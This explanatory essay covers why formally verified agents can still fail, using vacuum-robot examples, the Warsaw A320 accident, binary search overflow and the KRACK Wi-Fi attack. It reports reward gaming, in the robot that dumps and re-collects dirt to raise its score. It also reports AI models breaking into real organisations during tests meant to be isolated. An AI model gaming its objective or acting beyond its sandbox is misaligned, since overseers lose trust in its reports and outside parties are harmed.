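# Validity and verification: how an agent proved correct can still behave badly

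## What does a proof about an agent promise, and how can the agent still fail?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or the design of a machine, has a precisely stated property. It developed around ordinary software, and artificial intelligence researchers want to extend it to agents, meaning robots, driving systems and other programs that sense and act on their surroundings. Such a proof can be very strong because it covers every case within its scope, including cases no tester would think to try.

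An agent can still do harm even if the proof about it is correct, for two reasons. The proof rests on assumptions about the world in which the agent will work, and these may be false. The proof also concerns a requirement that somebody wrote down, which may differ from what people want.

Verification means showing, ideally by proof, that a system meets its formal requirements. Validity concerns whether a system that meets those requirements is also free of unwanted behaviour, and engineers call checking for this "validation".

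### Agents, requirements and proofs

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (2010) define an agent as anything we can regard as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot has cameras for sensors and motors for actuators. A program may have incoming files as its sensors and outgoing messages as its actuators. The environment is everything outside the agent that matters to its task.

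On this account, an agent's behaviour is a function that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of sensor readings. Russell and Norvig distinguish this function from the agent program, which is the code that computes it on a physical machine. A proof about the function alone does not show that the code computes it correctly.

A formal requirement is a property of behaviour stated precisely enough that it can be proved or disproved mathematically. "Both squares are clean after at most three actions" is a formal requirement, but "Keep the floor reasonably clean" is too vague to be one. The written collection of these requirements is the specification, and in formal verification "correct" means only that the system conforms to it. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Wayne, 2025), an essay in the author's programming newsletter, shows how little this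 can guarantee. If a function should add one to a whole number, but its specification requires only that it accept and return a whole number, then a version that subtracts one is provably correct.

Testing, the more familiar way to gain confidence in a system, means running it on some inputs and checking the results. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. This is mostly because there are too many possible inputs to try. A program that takes two 32-bit integers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need nearly 600 years. With a proof, we can cover all of them at once by reasoning from the program's text. But when the set of possible inputs is finite, trying every one is itself a proof, as Wayne discusses in another essay, *Testing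 can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*.

Tests do have an advantage over proofs, because a test runs the actual machine, with whatever faults and oddities it has, while a proof covers only what a description of the machine includes. Donald Knuth, another computer scientist, attached a warning to some of his code in 1977: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2014) print his remark next to Dijkstra's. The pairing seems right, since each man pointed to a gap in one method that the other can partly fill.

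### The form of the theorem

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form of a proof about an agent as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Here φ (phi) is the environment assumption, a statement about the world that the proof takes as given, and ψ (psi) is the formal requirement. An agent is verified if somebody has proved "if φ then ψ" for it.

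Proofs about ordinary software also rest on assumptions. But as Russell and colleagues point out, ordinary software is proved correct relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, whereas a robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. To prove something about a household robot, for example, the designer must describe the features of the household on which the proof depends.

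### A theorem about a two-square floor

The smallest example is a world that Russell and Norvig invented for teaching. A robot vacuum cleaner stands in one of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. It senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck, or do nothing. It follows one rule: if its square is dirty, suck; otherwise, move to the other square.

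Let ψ be the requirement that both squares are clean after at most three actions and stay clean from then on.

A first attempt at φ would probably have three parts: the dirt sensor reads "dirty" exactly when the present square is dirty, sucking cleans that square, and clean squares stay clean. The proof also requires that the robot correctly sense which square it is in and that its moves work. If the location sensor were wrong, a robot in B might try to move right, run into the wall and stay in B while the dirt lay in A. Such assumptions are easy to overlook until one tries to write out the proof.

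With all five parts in φ, the theorem "if φ then ψ" is true, and one can prove it by checking every starting state. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them, because the robot can start in two places and each of the two squares can be clean or dirty.

| Robot starts in | Square A | Square B | Actions until both are clean | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dirty | dirty | suck, right, suck | 3 |
| A | dirty | clean | suck | 1 |
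| A | clean | dirty | right, suck | 2 |
| A | clean | clean | none | 0 |
| B | dirty | dirty | suck, left, suck | 3 |
| B | clean | dirty | suck | 1 |
| B | dirty | clean | left, suck | 2 |
| B | clean | clean | none | 0 |

The longest case uses every part of φ. The robot starts in A and both squares are dirty. The sensor is correct, so it reads "dirty" and the robot sucks. Sucking works, so A is now clean. The sensor then reads "clean", and because the robot identifies its location correctly and its moves work, it arrives in B. A has stayed clean. The sensor reads "dirty" again, the robot sucks, and B is clean after the third action. Clean squares stay clean, so both squares remain clean from then on. No case needs more than three actions, which completes the proof.

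In a world this small, going through the eight cases is nearly the same as testing, but the table covers every run of any robot that satisfies φ. Someone who puts a real robot in each of the eight positions and watches it succeed has learned only about those eight runs, and the sensor may stick on the ninth.

Russell and Norvig make a stronger claim about the same robot. They give it one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps and claim that, under assumptions like these, no other agent has a higher expected score. They leave the proof as an exercise. This kind of score, which they call a performance measure, ranks behaviours from worse to better, while a formal requirement only separates those that pass from those that fail.

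A proof can avoid the assumptions φ about the environment to some extent. The statement "whenever the dirt sensor reads 'dirty', the robot sucks" follows from the robot's rule alone, without any assumption about dirt or floors. Where nobody can model the environment well, a practical option mentioned by Russell and colleagues is to prove that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. But such a proof doesn't show that the robot will clean the floor, which is its purpose.

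### How the robot fails with its proof intact

Russell and colleagues describe two ways in which a verified agent can fail to be beneficial. The environment assumption φ may be false in the real world, so that the agent's behaviour violates ψ. Or the agent may satisfy ψ and still behave in ways that people find highly undesirable, either because φ is false or because ψ was wrong. That makes three cases, and the two-square robot can illustrate each.

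A robot whose dirt sensor sticks on "clean" drives right, left, right, left, and never sucks. In six of the eight starting states at least one square is dirty and stays dirty, so ψ fails. In the other two, the floor is already clean, so ψ holds anyway. The theorem is still true, because it covers only robots with working sensors. Russell and Norvig compare this to the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone removes the ball on the way, the beetle goes on to mime plugging the nest without it. The beetle's evolved behaviour assumes that it still has the ball, and fails when that assumption is false.

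A false φ removes the guarantee, but it need not lead to a bad result. If the suction is weak and sometimes fails at the first try, the sensor still reads "dirty", so the robot keeps sucking until the square is clean. Starting from two dirty squares, it now needs four or more actions, which breaks ψ, but the owner would hardly notice. Wayne observes that code can likewise be free of bugs even when the assumptions behind its proof no longer hold, because people add some assumptions only to make the proof easier.

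In the next failure, square A is clean except for an earring, which the sensor mistakes for dirt. The robot sucks up the earring, then moves to B and cleans that too. Both squares are clean after at most three actions and stay clean, as ψ requires. But φ was false, because the sensor reported dirt where there was none. Had φ been true, the robot would have moved on and left the earring alone. This is the case in which Russell and colleagues trace the harm to satisfying ψ while φ is violated. It is arguably worse than the stuck sensor in one respect, because checking whether the robot met its requirement would reveal a dirty floor but not a missing earring.

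If the earring instead lies in a square that really is dirty, the sensor is right and all five parts of φ are true, but the robot still takes the earring away. The fault is now in ψ, which should have required the robot to remove nothing except dirt. Someone could put the fault back in φ by adding a sixth assumption, that only dirt ever lies on the floor. The loss is the same in each version, but whether it counts as a fault in φ or in ψ depends on where the earring lay and how somebody phrased the assumptions.

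The robot can also fail when φ is true. If both squares are clean, its rule to move whenever its current square is clean makes it drive back and forth until the battery runs out, which ψ does not forbid. Russell and Norvig note that the robot would do poorly if it lost a point for each move. Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong ψ with another of the textbook's examples, in which a robot told to clean up as much dirt as possible dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again.

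A sensible owner would extend ψ to require that both squares are clean after at most three actions and stay clean, and that the robot stands still from then on. The old robot fails this requirement, as anyone trying to prove that it meets the requirement would immediately discover. A robot can meet the requirement if it records which squares it has found clean or has cleaned. It stops as soon as both squares are on the record, which takes at most three actions from any of the eight starting states.

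But the repair makes the robot depend more heavily on φ. If a child drops crumbs in square A an hour later, the assumption that clean squares stay clean is false. The old robot is still moving between the squares, so it sucks up the crumbs within two actions. The new one has recorded A as clean and stopped moving, so the crumbs stay. Russell and Norvig recommend occasional checks for floors that can become dirty again, but the improved ψ does not require them. So one cannot always fix the requirement and the assumptions separately.

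Wrong requirements also turn up in proofs about real programs. Wayne runs a project called Let's Prove Leftpad, to which people submit verified versions of a small program that pads text on the left to a given width. A critic recently argued that most of these versions, if not all, have bugs. Users want the text to fill the right number of places on the screen, but the proofs establish only that it has the right length as the programming language counts length. A Hebrew letter with several marks attached can count as several characters while filling a single place. Length in this sense is a measurable proxy for what users want, and it works in most cases. The better property is hard to prove and may be hard even to express, since nobody has a formula for text that readers will perceive as lined up.

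### Two questions from software engineering

Russell and colleagues sum up verification as the question "Did I build the system right?" and validity as "Did I build the right system?" The proof of "if φ then ψ" concerns the first question. The lost earring and the endless driving are both problems of validity.

The stuck sensor is a less clear example of a validity problem. As the agenda defines it, validity concerns systems that meet their formal requirements, and a robot that leaves the dirt where it is does not meet ψ. But the robot still satisfies the conditional "if φ then ψ", which is presumably why the agenda discusses false assumptions under validity.

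Engineers had been using both questions for decades. They usually credit them to software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 article on verifying and validating software requirements. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives his wording as "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" The questions may be older, because Boehm (1979) had already given a conference talk with nearly the same title, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*. The version with "system" in place of "product" was also in use long before the agenda, since Easterbrook (2010), in *The difference between verification and validation*, reproduces it from a list of answers he drafted for NASA in the 1990s.

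Boehm's formal definitions are narrower than his slogans. UC Irvine's teaching slides, *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), reproduce the definitions from the 1984 article. Verification determines whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements from the previous phase. Validation evaluates the software at the end of development to ensure that it complies with the software requirements. Under these definitions, a program could pass validation by complying with a mistaken requirement. Easterbrook's distinction is more useful for proofs. In his version, verification compares the software with the specification, and validation compares the specification with what the customer needs. He calls verification relatively objective and validation extremely subjective.

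Some people don't think the distinction between verification and validation is worth keeping. A US committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software reported, in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, that practitioners no longer try to separate the two activities. Easterbrook similarly advised NASA's engineers to forget the distinction and think of a box of tools. This makes sense for people running a project, since trying out a single prototype can expose both a coding error and a misunderstood need. The distinction is harder to drop when working with proofs. A proof can show that an agent satisfies ψ, but not that ψ is desirable, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check ψ against. Even so, Easterbrook told a reader that most software-related accidents come from a failure to validate, though he gave no figures.

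Russell and colleagues also include security and control in their agenda, alongside verification and validity. Security means preventing intentional manipulation by unauthorised people. Control is how humans keep meaningful authority over a running system, and it addresses the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

For the vacuum robot, whether a failure is one of validity or security depends on who caused it. Dust covering the dirt sensor is a failure of validity, while a neighbour taping over it out of spite is a failure of security. The cause makes no difference to the theorem, since φ is false either way. Russell and colleagues remark, under security, that verification is only as strong as the assumptions beneath the specification. Control would be a switch that stops the robot. The switch can't make φ true or ψ right, but it limits the damage when they are not, provided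 that someone notices in time. It would end the endless driving, though it probably wouldn't save the earring.

### One bug, two descriptions

The relocated earring suggests that a false assumption can't always be clearly distinguished from a wrong requirement. A well-known bug in real software is another example.

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item and discards the lower half of the list if that item is too small, or the upper half if it is too large. It then repeats this on what remains. To find the middle, it adds the positions of the two ends, `low` and `high`, and divides by two. Jon Bentley proved a program of this kind correct in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986), and also tested it. Twenty years later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's program contained a bug, as did the version Bloch himself had written for Java's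 standard library. The bug in Bloch's version had gone unnoticed for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program.

The bug is in the addition. A 32-bit integer in Java can be no larger than 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, or 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. In a list of 1.5 billion items, with positions from 0 to 1,499,999,999, the search first checks position 749,999,999. If the item there is too small, `low` becomes 750,000,000. The two ends now add up to 2,249,999,999, which is over the limit, so the machine stores −2,044,967,297. Half of that is about minus one billion, which is not a position in the list. A Java program then stops with an error, and a C program may do anything. Bentley's tests had no realistic chance of reaching the bug. According to Bloch, it can appear once a list has about a billion elements, a size that nobody had in mind in the 1980s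 but that had become common at Google by 2006.

Wayne classifies this failure as proving the wrong property, because such proofs showed that the search works with unbounded integers, while many programming languages use bounded ones. He concedes that one could just as well call it a broken assumption, namely that integers cannot overflow.

Both descriptions can be stated in terms of φ and ψ. In the first, φ includes the assumption that no sum exceeds what the machine can hold. ψ is then exactly what users want, but φ is false for very long lists. In the second, φ contains only the assumption that the list is sorted, and ψ concerns a search that calculates with the unlimited integers of mathematics. φ can then be true, but ψ is about a different program from the one on the machine. Programmers have had a version of this argument. *A survey of binary search* mentions numerous discussions of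 whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type.

Whether the error is described as a false assumption or a wrong property probably matters most for the repair. Someone who sees a false assumption can try to make it true, for instance by refusing lists above a certain length, while someone who sees a wrong property will restate it for 32-bit integers and change the program until a new proof succeeds. Bloch proposed a change to the program, computing the middle as `low + (high - low) / 2`, which can never exceed `high`. Software can now do much of the restating. The documentation of SBV, a theorem-proving library for Haskell, includes the old midpoint calculation as an example. When the integers are modelled as 32-bit numbers, SBV reports the overflow in the addition.

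### When the proof itself is wrong

Neither description of the bug implies a mistake in Bentley's reasoning, but a harsher reading is possible. Bentley wrote that the line in question sets the midpoint to the average of the two ends, rounded down. If he meant his theorem to cover the program as it runs on a real machine, that step is false and the proof is faulty. An informal proof can leave it unclear which theorem its author meant. Proof-checking software requires the theorem to be stated explicitly, so readers can at least check whether its assumptions hold.

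A faulty proof fails to establish its own theorem. For example, someone might claim to prove that the two-square robot always finishes within two actions, but forget the two starting states in which both squares are dirty. The claim is true for the other six states. When both squares are dirty, the robot needs three actions, even if every sensor and motor works. In that case φ is true and ψ is false, which a valid proof rules out. Anyone who observes this, and is sure that φ held, knows to look for a mistake in the proof or a mismatch between the proof and the robot's actual program.

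Wayne considers invalid proofs fairly common when people write them by hand and a colleague checks them by reading. He finds them much rarer with proof-checking software. An invalid proof can still pass if the checker has a bug, or if the author told it to accept a step without proof, meaning to return to it, and never did. Checker bugs worry people a good deal, but Wayne thinks they occur far less often than any other way for verified code to go wrong.

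Wayne calls false assumptions arguably the most important source of bugs in verified code, and the most subtle. The assumptions he lists for an ordinary program include that there is enough memory, no other process alters the variables, the compiler translates correctly, the hardware has no faults, and the operating system does not interfere. Engineers use the term trusted computing base for the things a proof relies on but does not prove, such as the compiler, the operating system and the proof checker. Wayne adds that any of these assumptions can stop being true well after the code is in use.

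## What happens when an assumption about the environment is false?

If the assumption φ is false, the theorem "if φ then ψ" guarantees nothing about the agent's behavior, not even a slightly weaker ψ or ψ most of the time. Logicians count an "if … then" statement as true whenever its first part is false, so the theorem stays true whatever the agent does.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, give the example of a railway crossing whose controller starts to lower the gate when a train is 200 metres away. The gate must be down whenever a train is in the crossing. They assume that the gate comes down within ten seconds and that trains travel slower than 72 km/h, or 200 metres in ten seconds. Under those assumptions, the controller meets the requirement. If the gate takes the full ten seconds, a train at 73 km/h arrives about a seventh of a second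 before the gate is down, and a train at 144 km/h arrives five seconds before. The proof covers neither case, although the first is probably harmless and the second could kill someone.

A graded guarantee has to be proved separately, and for most systems nobody has a formula that would provide one. The crossing is an easy case, because a train moving at a steady v metres per second, with v above 20, arrives at most 10 − 200/v seconds before the gate is down. This new theorem covers fast trains but still depends on the gate closing within ten seconds.

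A set of assumptions can also be false because two of them contradict each other. No environment then satisfies both, and every requirement, however absurd, follows from them. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde therefore makes consistency one of the conditions of a satisfaction argument, his term for an argument that a system will meet its requirements.

### The world, the machine and the requirement

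In their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a scheme for making assumptions about the environment explicit. Zave sums up the paper's lesson by saying that requirements are entirely about the environment.

The scheme has three kinds of statement, which University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines after the 1997 paper. Domain knowledge, W, describes the environment as it is without the machine or in spite of it. The requirement, R, describes the environment as the customer would like it to be. The machine specification, S, describes what the machine itself should do, in terms that a programmer can implement directly. (This is narrower than "specification" in the sense of all the written formal requirements.) The design is adequate if R follows from W and S together:

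W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means we can deduce what is on its right from what is on its left. In the railway crossing example, W contains the gate's speed and the trains' speed limit, S is the rule to lower the gate at 200 metres, and R is the requirement that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing.

W is necessary because a machine has access to only a small part of its environment. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls this part the shared phenomena, meaning events and states that belong to both the machine and the world, such as a sensor switching on. Customers usually care about things outside this part. For the vacuum robot on the two-square floor, "whenever the dirt sensor reads 'dirty', the robot sucks" belongs to S, and "both squares are clean" belongs to R. The assumptions that the sensor is accurate and that the suction is strong enough to remove the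 dirt belong to W, and without them R can't be proved from S.

The scheme has the form "if φ then ψ", with W as φ and R as ψ. The proof first shows that the program satisfies S, then that W and S entail R. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, counts both steps as verification, but counts checking whether the engineers found all the relevant facts about the environment as part of validation. A false W undermines only the second step. The program still satisfies S, so someone who inspects the machine alone will find nothing wrong with it.

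Jackson insists that the symbol stand for a deduction, not just the bare claim that R holds whenever W and S do. The bare claim would be another assertion about the environment that nobody had written into W. If every fact the argument uses has to be listed, critics can ask whether each one is true.

### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

The standard example in this literature is a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) mentions no formal proof, but the aircraft's braking logic closely fits the pattern of a system that meets its specification and still fails because an assumption about the environment is false.

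An A320 has three ways to slow down after landing. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift, thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in flight could bring the aircraft down, so R is roughly that both work on the runway and stay shut in the air. The computer has to infer whether the aircraft is on the runway from whether the shock absorbers of the two main landing-gear legs are compressed and how fast the wheels are turning.

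| Device | Condition for it to work | Time after first touchdown at Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both shock absorbers compressed, with at least 6,300 kg on each, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots | Fully open after about 11 seconds |
| Thrust reversers | Both shock absorbers compressed | Full power after about 14 seconds |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels turning above a threshold speed | Working after about 13 seconds |

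The commission gives the wheel-brake threshold as 72 knots in its account of the accident, but as 0.8 of a reference speed calculated by the computer in its description of the system. Either way, the logic depends on the assumption in W that the aircraft is on the runway if and only if its weight compresses both shock absorbers or its wheels are spinning fast.

Other aircraft had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. A storm front passing over the airport also gave them a strong tailwind. The right-hand gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots, while the pilot was leaning the aircraft to the right against the crosswind. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the weight. The two shock absorbers need a combined load of 12,600 kg to register the ground, about a fifth of the aircraft's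 58,884 kg. The left one did not register it until nine seconds later, 1,525 metres along the runway.

Wheel speed was also a poor sign of whether the aircraft was on the ground. Water covered the runway, and the tyres were aquaplaning, riding on a film of water instead of gripping the surface. Aquaplaning wheels may turn slowly, or not at all, while the aircraft travels fast. The commission thought aquaplaning had probably begun at the start of the landing roll. The wheel brakes came on about four seconds after the left gear had registered contact.

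The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died.

The words "exactly when" in W combine two assumptions. The first is that if both shock absorbers are compressed, the aircraft is on the ground. This was true throughout, and it protects passengers from spoilers opening in flight. The second is that if the aircraft is on the ground, the sensors will show it. This was false for nine seconds, during which the aircraft covered about 755 metres. The problem was worse because the spoilers, which press the wheels onto the runway by destroying lift, could open only after something else had pressed the wheels down or set them spinning.

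Godfrey and colleagues teach a shorter version, in which reverse thrust depended on pulses from the turning wheels and aquaplaning stopped the pulses. Van Lamsweerde also points to an assumed link between turning wheels and moving along the runway, but says only that it "might have" caused the incident. According to the commission, the reversers depended only on the shock absorbers, so the water can't explain why the reversers were late. The wet runway may have blocked the second way of triggering the spoilers, and it probably delayed the wheel brakes. The rest of the delay came from the light, lopsided touchdown. The lesson about W still holds, but replacing only the wheel sensors would have left the reversers just as late.

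The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said the braking logic only limited what they could do. The tailwind was well above the permitted 10 knots, and the pilots could still have broken off the landing. One could express this by adding to W the assumption that pilots land within the limits, which would make the crew responsible when it is false. But Lufthansa's own manual allowed up to 20 extra knots of speed in wind shear where the runway was long enough, so an approved procedure contributed to the light touchdown.

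The commission calculated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. Earlier braking might have saved it, though the commission does not claim this. It recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override, because the pilots could not open the spoilers or reversers when the logic blocked them. An override would make R depend less on the sensors and more on pilots never using it in the air.

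### A Wi-Fi handshake and its proof

There was no theorem in the Warsaw case, but there were at least two about protected Wi-Fi. KRACK, an attack that researchers published in 2017, contradicted neither.

When a laptop joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, the device that runs the network. This "4-way handshake" confirms that each side knows the network's secret and produces a fresh key for encrypting data. Vanhoef and Piessens note in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the handshake had withstood attack for 14 years and had been proved secure. In slides of the same name, Vanhoef (2017) dates the proof to 2005 and specifies that it showed the negotiated key stays secret. Vanhoef reminded another audience that researchers had also proved the security of the encryption protocol that uses the key.

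The laptop and the access point each contribute a random number, and both compute the same key from these numbers and their shared secret. The access point then sends the third message. The laptop answers with the fourth, installs the key and starts to encrypt. It combines the key with a counter value, called a nonce, which must be different for every packet. An attacker positioned between the laptop and the access point blocks the fourth message. Because radio links sometimes lose messages, the access point is designed to resend the third message when it gets no reply. The laptop then installs the same key again, which resets the counter, so it encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used.

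A repeated nonce matters because the key and the nonce together determine a string of bits, K, which the laptop adds to the message bit by bit without carrying (written ⊕). Suppose that it encrypts two messages, P₁ and P₂, with the same K:

C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

K has cancelled out, so an attacker who records both encrypted packets and can guess the first message, perhaps because it is a routine request, can work out the second without learning the key.

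This is why the proved properties still held. The key was secret, and each side had been talking to the other. The model behind the handshake proof covered how the two sides agree on a key but not when a device should install it, so it could not represent a second installation. In the lecture notes *XIII. WIFI*, Kutyłowski (2022) makes the more general point that the proofs "do not model all scenarios" and adds that the attack violates the cryptographic assumption that no such starting value occurs twice.

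The encryption is secure if nonces never repeat under one key, but the handshake theorem showed only that the key is secret. When the handshake supplies keys for the encryption, the handshake theorem must guarantee what the encryption theorem assumes, and it did not. As with the binary search bug, we can say either that the handshake's specification ψ was too weak, because it should have required the device to install each key only once, or that the encryption's assumption φ was false.

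Repairing the fault took more than one attempt. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) found that an attacker could still force devices to reinstall the key for group traffic by combining handshake messages with messages from Wi-Fi's sleep mode. They concluded that prevention was harder than expected and that formal models of the Wi-Fi standard would help. Other researchers then built a model that includes the sleep mode and allows nonces to repeat. The model reproduces the attacks when there are no countermeasures. With certain countermeasures in place, the researchers proved that the keys remain secret, a result more useful than the old proof mainly because it assumes less.

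### Pilots and intruding aircraft

Some proofs have to make assumptions about people. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin and colleagues (2015) worked out the positions and speeds from which each piece of advice is safe. They proved the result with theorem-proving software and compared it with the advice a real version of the system gives.

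The theorem assumes that the pilot who receives the advice follows it, accelerating up or down at no less than a stated rate until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. In the simplest version the pilot reacts at once, and a further version allows for a delay. The theorem also assumes that the intruding aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant speed.

In some encounters, the real system's advice conflicted with the theorem. These conflicts are strong evidence of a fault in the advice, rather than in the flying, because they arise even under the favourable assumptions that the pilot obeys and the intruder flies straight. The evidence is weaker where the advice passed, because an intruder with a similar system may receive its own advice and manoeuvre. φ would then be false in just the kind of encounter the system exists to handle.

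### Kinds of assumption

van Lamsweerde separates facts that hold because of natural laws from two kinds of statement that can fail. "Domain hypotheses" describe the world, for example that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 degrees. "Expectations" prescribe how people or devices should behave, although the machine can't make them do so. For proofs about agents it also helps to ask which part of the world an assumption concerns, because the remedies differ.

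A system that relies on a sensor assumes that its readings indicate some fact about the environment. Van Lamsweerde discusses an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver then wants to start. He tests this assumption by looking for circumstances that would make it false. On a hot summer day, for example, the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so the brake could release although nobody has touched the pedal. A more accurate sensor would not help, because the engine speed really did rise. The designer needs a different sign of what the driver wants, such as the driver pressing a button.

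Assumptions about actuators can fail after the machine has acted. Jackson describes a lift whose floor sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The machine then switches off the motor, and the car rises another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch short of the floor. If wear lets the car coast for 12 inches, it stops almost 4 inches too high, even though the machine switched off the motor at the right moment.

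Actions can also have effects further away than anyone assumed. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated. Nobody had proved a theorem about those tests, but their safety also depended on an assumption about the environment that was false.

Whether an assumption about people is true often depends on where the system is used. Easterbrook's example is a door that opens for anyone who types a valid password. It keeps strangers out of an office whose staff remember their passwords and keep them secret. In a care home, where residents can't remember their passwords and share them, the same door still meets its specification but lets in the wrong people. Designers can sometimes make such an assumption true by training people or writing procedures for them, which is one reason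 van Lamsweerde treats expectations as a separate category.

Adversaries need separate treatment because they choose when an assumption fails. Godfrey and colleagues advise engineers to decide which failures to guard against by weighing how likely each one is and how serious it would be. They ignore power cuts at traffic lights where power cuts are rare, which seems reasonable. The same calculation would have been misleading for Wi-Fi. A handshake rarely loses its fourth message by accident while somebody is recording the traffic, but an attacker can make both happen whenever he likes.

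Finally, an assumption can be true when the proof is done and become false later, sometimes because of the system itself. Jackson says that W should describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, which requires a prediction. He says traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. For instance, drivers who get used to an automatic handbrake may stop checking whether it is on. Van Lamsweerde recommends recording which parts of the specification depend on which assumptions, so that engineers know what to revise when an assumption becomes false. Someone still has to notice that it has become false, either by inspection or with a runtime monitor, a program that checks the assumptions during operation.

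### Proofs about what the agent believes

A robot's designer knows its environment only in part, as Russell and colleagues observed, so some of the statements in φ will be guesses, however carefully someone sorts them. The agent could learn what the designer did not know, but Russell and colleagues warn that this makes verification harder. Learning replaces an assumption about the household with an assumption about the data, for instance that every training example is an independent draw from one fixed source. The guarantees of statistical learning theory mostly apply to somewhat unrealistic settings like this one, and even there they require prohibitively large samples.

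The alternative they mention, proving that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, comes from *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis and colleagues, 2013). The method applies to agents in which one component makes the decisions and separate components control motors and other continuous processes. The decision-making component stores beliefs, which are explicit statements such as "square A is dirty" that it adds or removes as sensor data arrive. A model checker, software that works through every state a program can reach, examines the component's choices under the different combinations of beliefs it might receive.

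For the vacuum robot, such a proof might show that the robot sucks whenever it believes its square is dirty. This theorem remains informative when the dirt sensor sticks. The method can also cover beliefs about faults. If the robot has a way to detect a stuck sensor, one can prove that it always calls its owner when it believes the sensor has stuck. After an accident, investigators who trust the proof can focus on how the agent came to have false beliefs.

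In Zave and Jackson's terms, the theorem establishes S, the specification, but not R, the requirement. It implies nothing about the floor without the further assumption that the robot's beliefs are accurate. The A320's braking logic would probably have passed a similar check, because it was specified to keep the reversers shut when the left shock absorber seemed uncompressed. Dennis and colleagues intend their result to be one part of a larger argument, with engineers analysing the physical side separately. That is sensible, but the Wi-Fi proofs show that combining separate analyses can go wrong. The physical analysis has to establish exactly what the proof about decisions assumes.

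The method therefore seems most useful where the decisions are complicated and the surroundings are hard to model. φ is still necessary, but the method can move some of the burden from W to S if the designer adds requirements about how the agent gets its beliefs. We don't excuse a driver who sincerely believed the road was clear but never looked. A designer could likewise require a vacuum robot to inspect any square it last saw more than half an hour ago, and could prove from its program that it will try to do so. The robot that had recorded square A as clean would then go back and, if its sensor and motors worked, find the crumbs.

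## What does the vacuum robot that dumps its dirt show?

An agent can also fail when every assumption in φ is true and all its beliefs are accurate, because the requirement itself is wrong. The usual example in artificial intelligence is the vacuum robot that dumps its dirt. Whether the robot behaves this way depends on exactly what earns points and what the robot can do.

### Two versions of the story

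In the 1995 edition of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig propose scoring a cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warn in a footnote that some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. The 2010 edition keeps the measure, but the agent instead cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Russell and colleagues repeat this version in their 2015 agenda and add the condition, unstated in the textbook, that the robot has an action for emptying its dirt container.

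This robot is scored on how much dirt it collects, not on whether the floor looks clean. Once the floor is clean, there is no dirt left to collect, so a robot with perfect sensors that works out exactly which actions maximise its score will dump the dirt and collect it again. Better reasoning would only help it find this strategy sooner.

A proof would not reveal the problem. Suppose ψ requires the robot to collect at least 500 units of dirt in 1,000 steps. On a floor that holds two units, we could prove that a dumping robot satisfies ψ and that no robot can satisfy it without dumping.

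### What each robot earns

On the same two-square floor, each square has one unit of dirt, and the robot starts in A with 1,000 steps. One suck picks up all the dirt on the robot's square, and one dump empties the whole container onto it.

An honest robot sucks up the dirt in A, moves to B and sucks up the dirt there. It has then collected two units, and the remaining 997 steps add nothing. The dumping robot starts with the same three actions, then alternates between dumping both units and sucking them up again. The 997 steps allow 498 rounds of dumping and sucking, with one step left over, so it collects 2 + 498 × 2 = 998 units.

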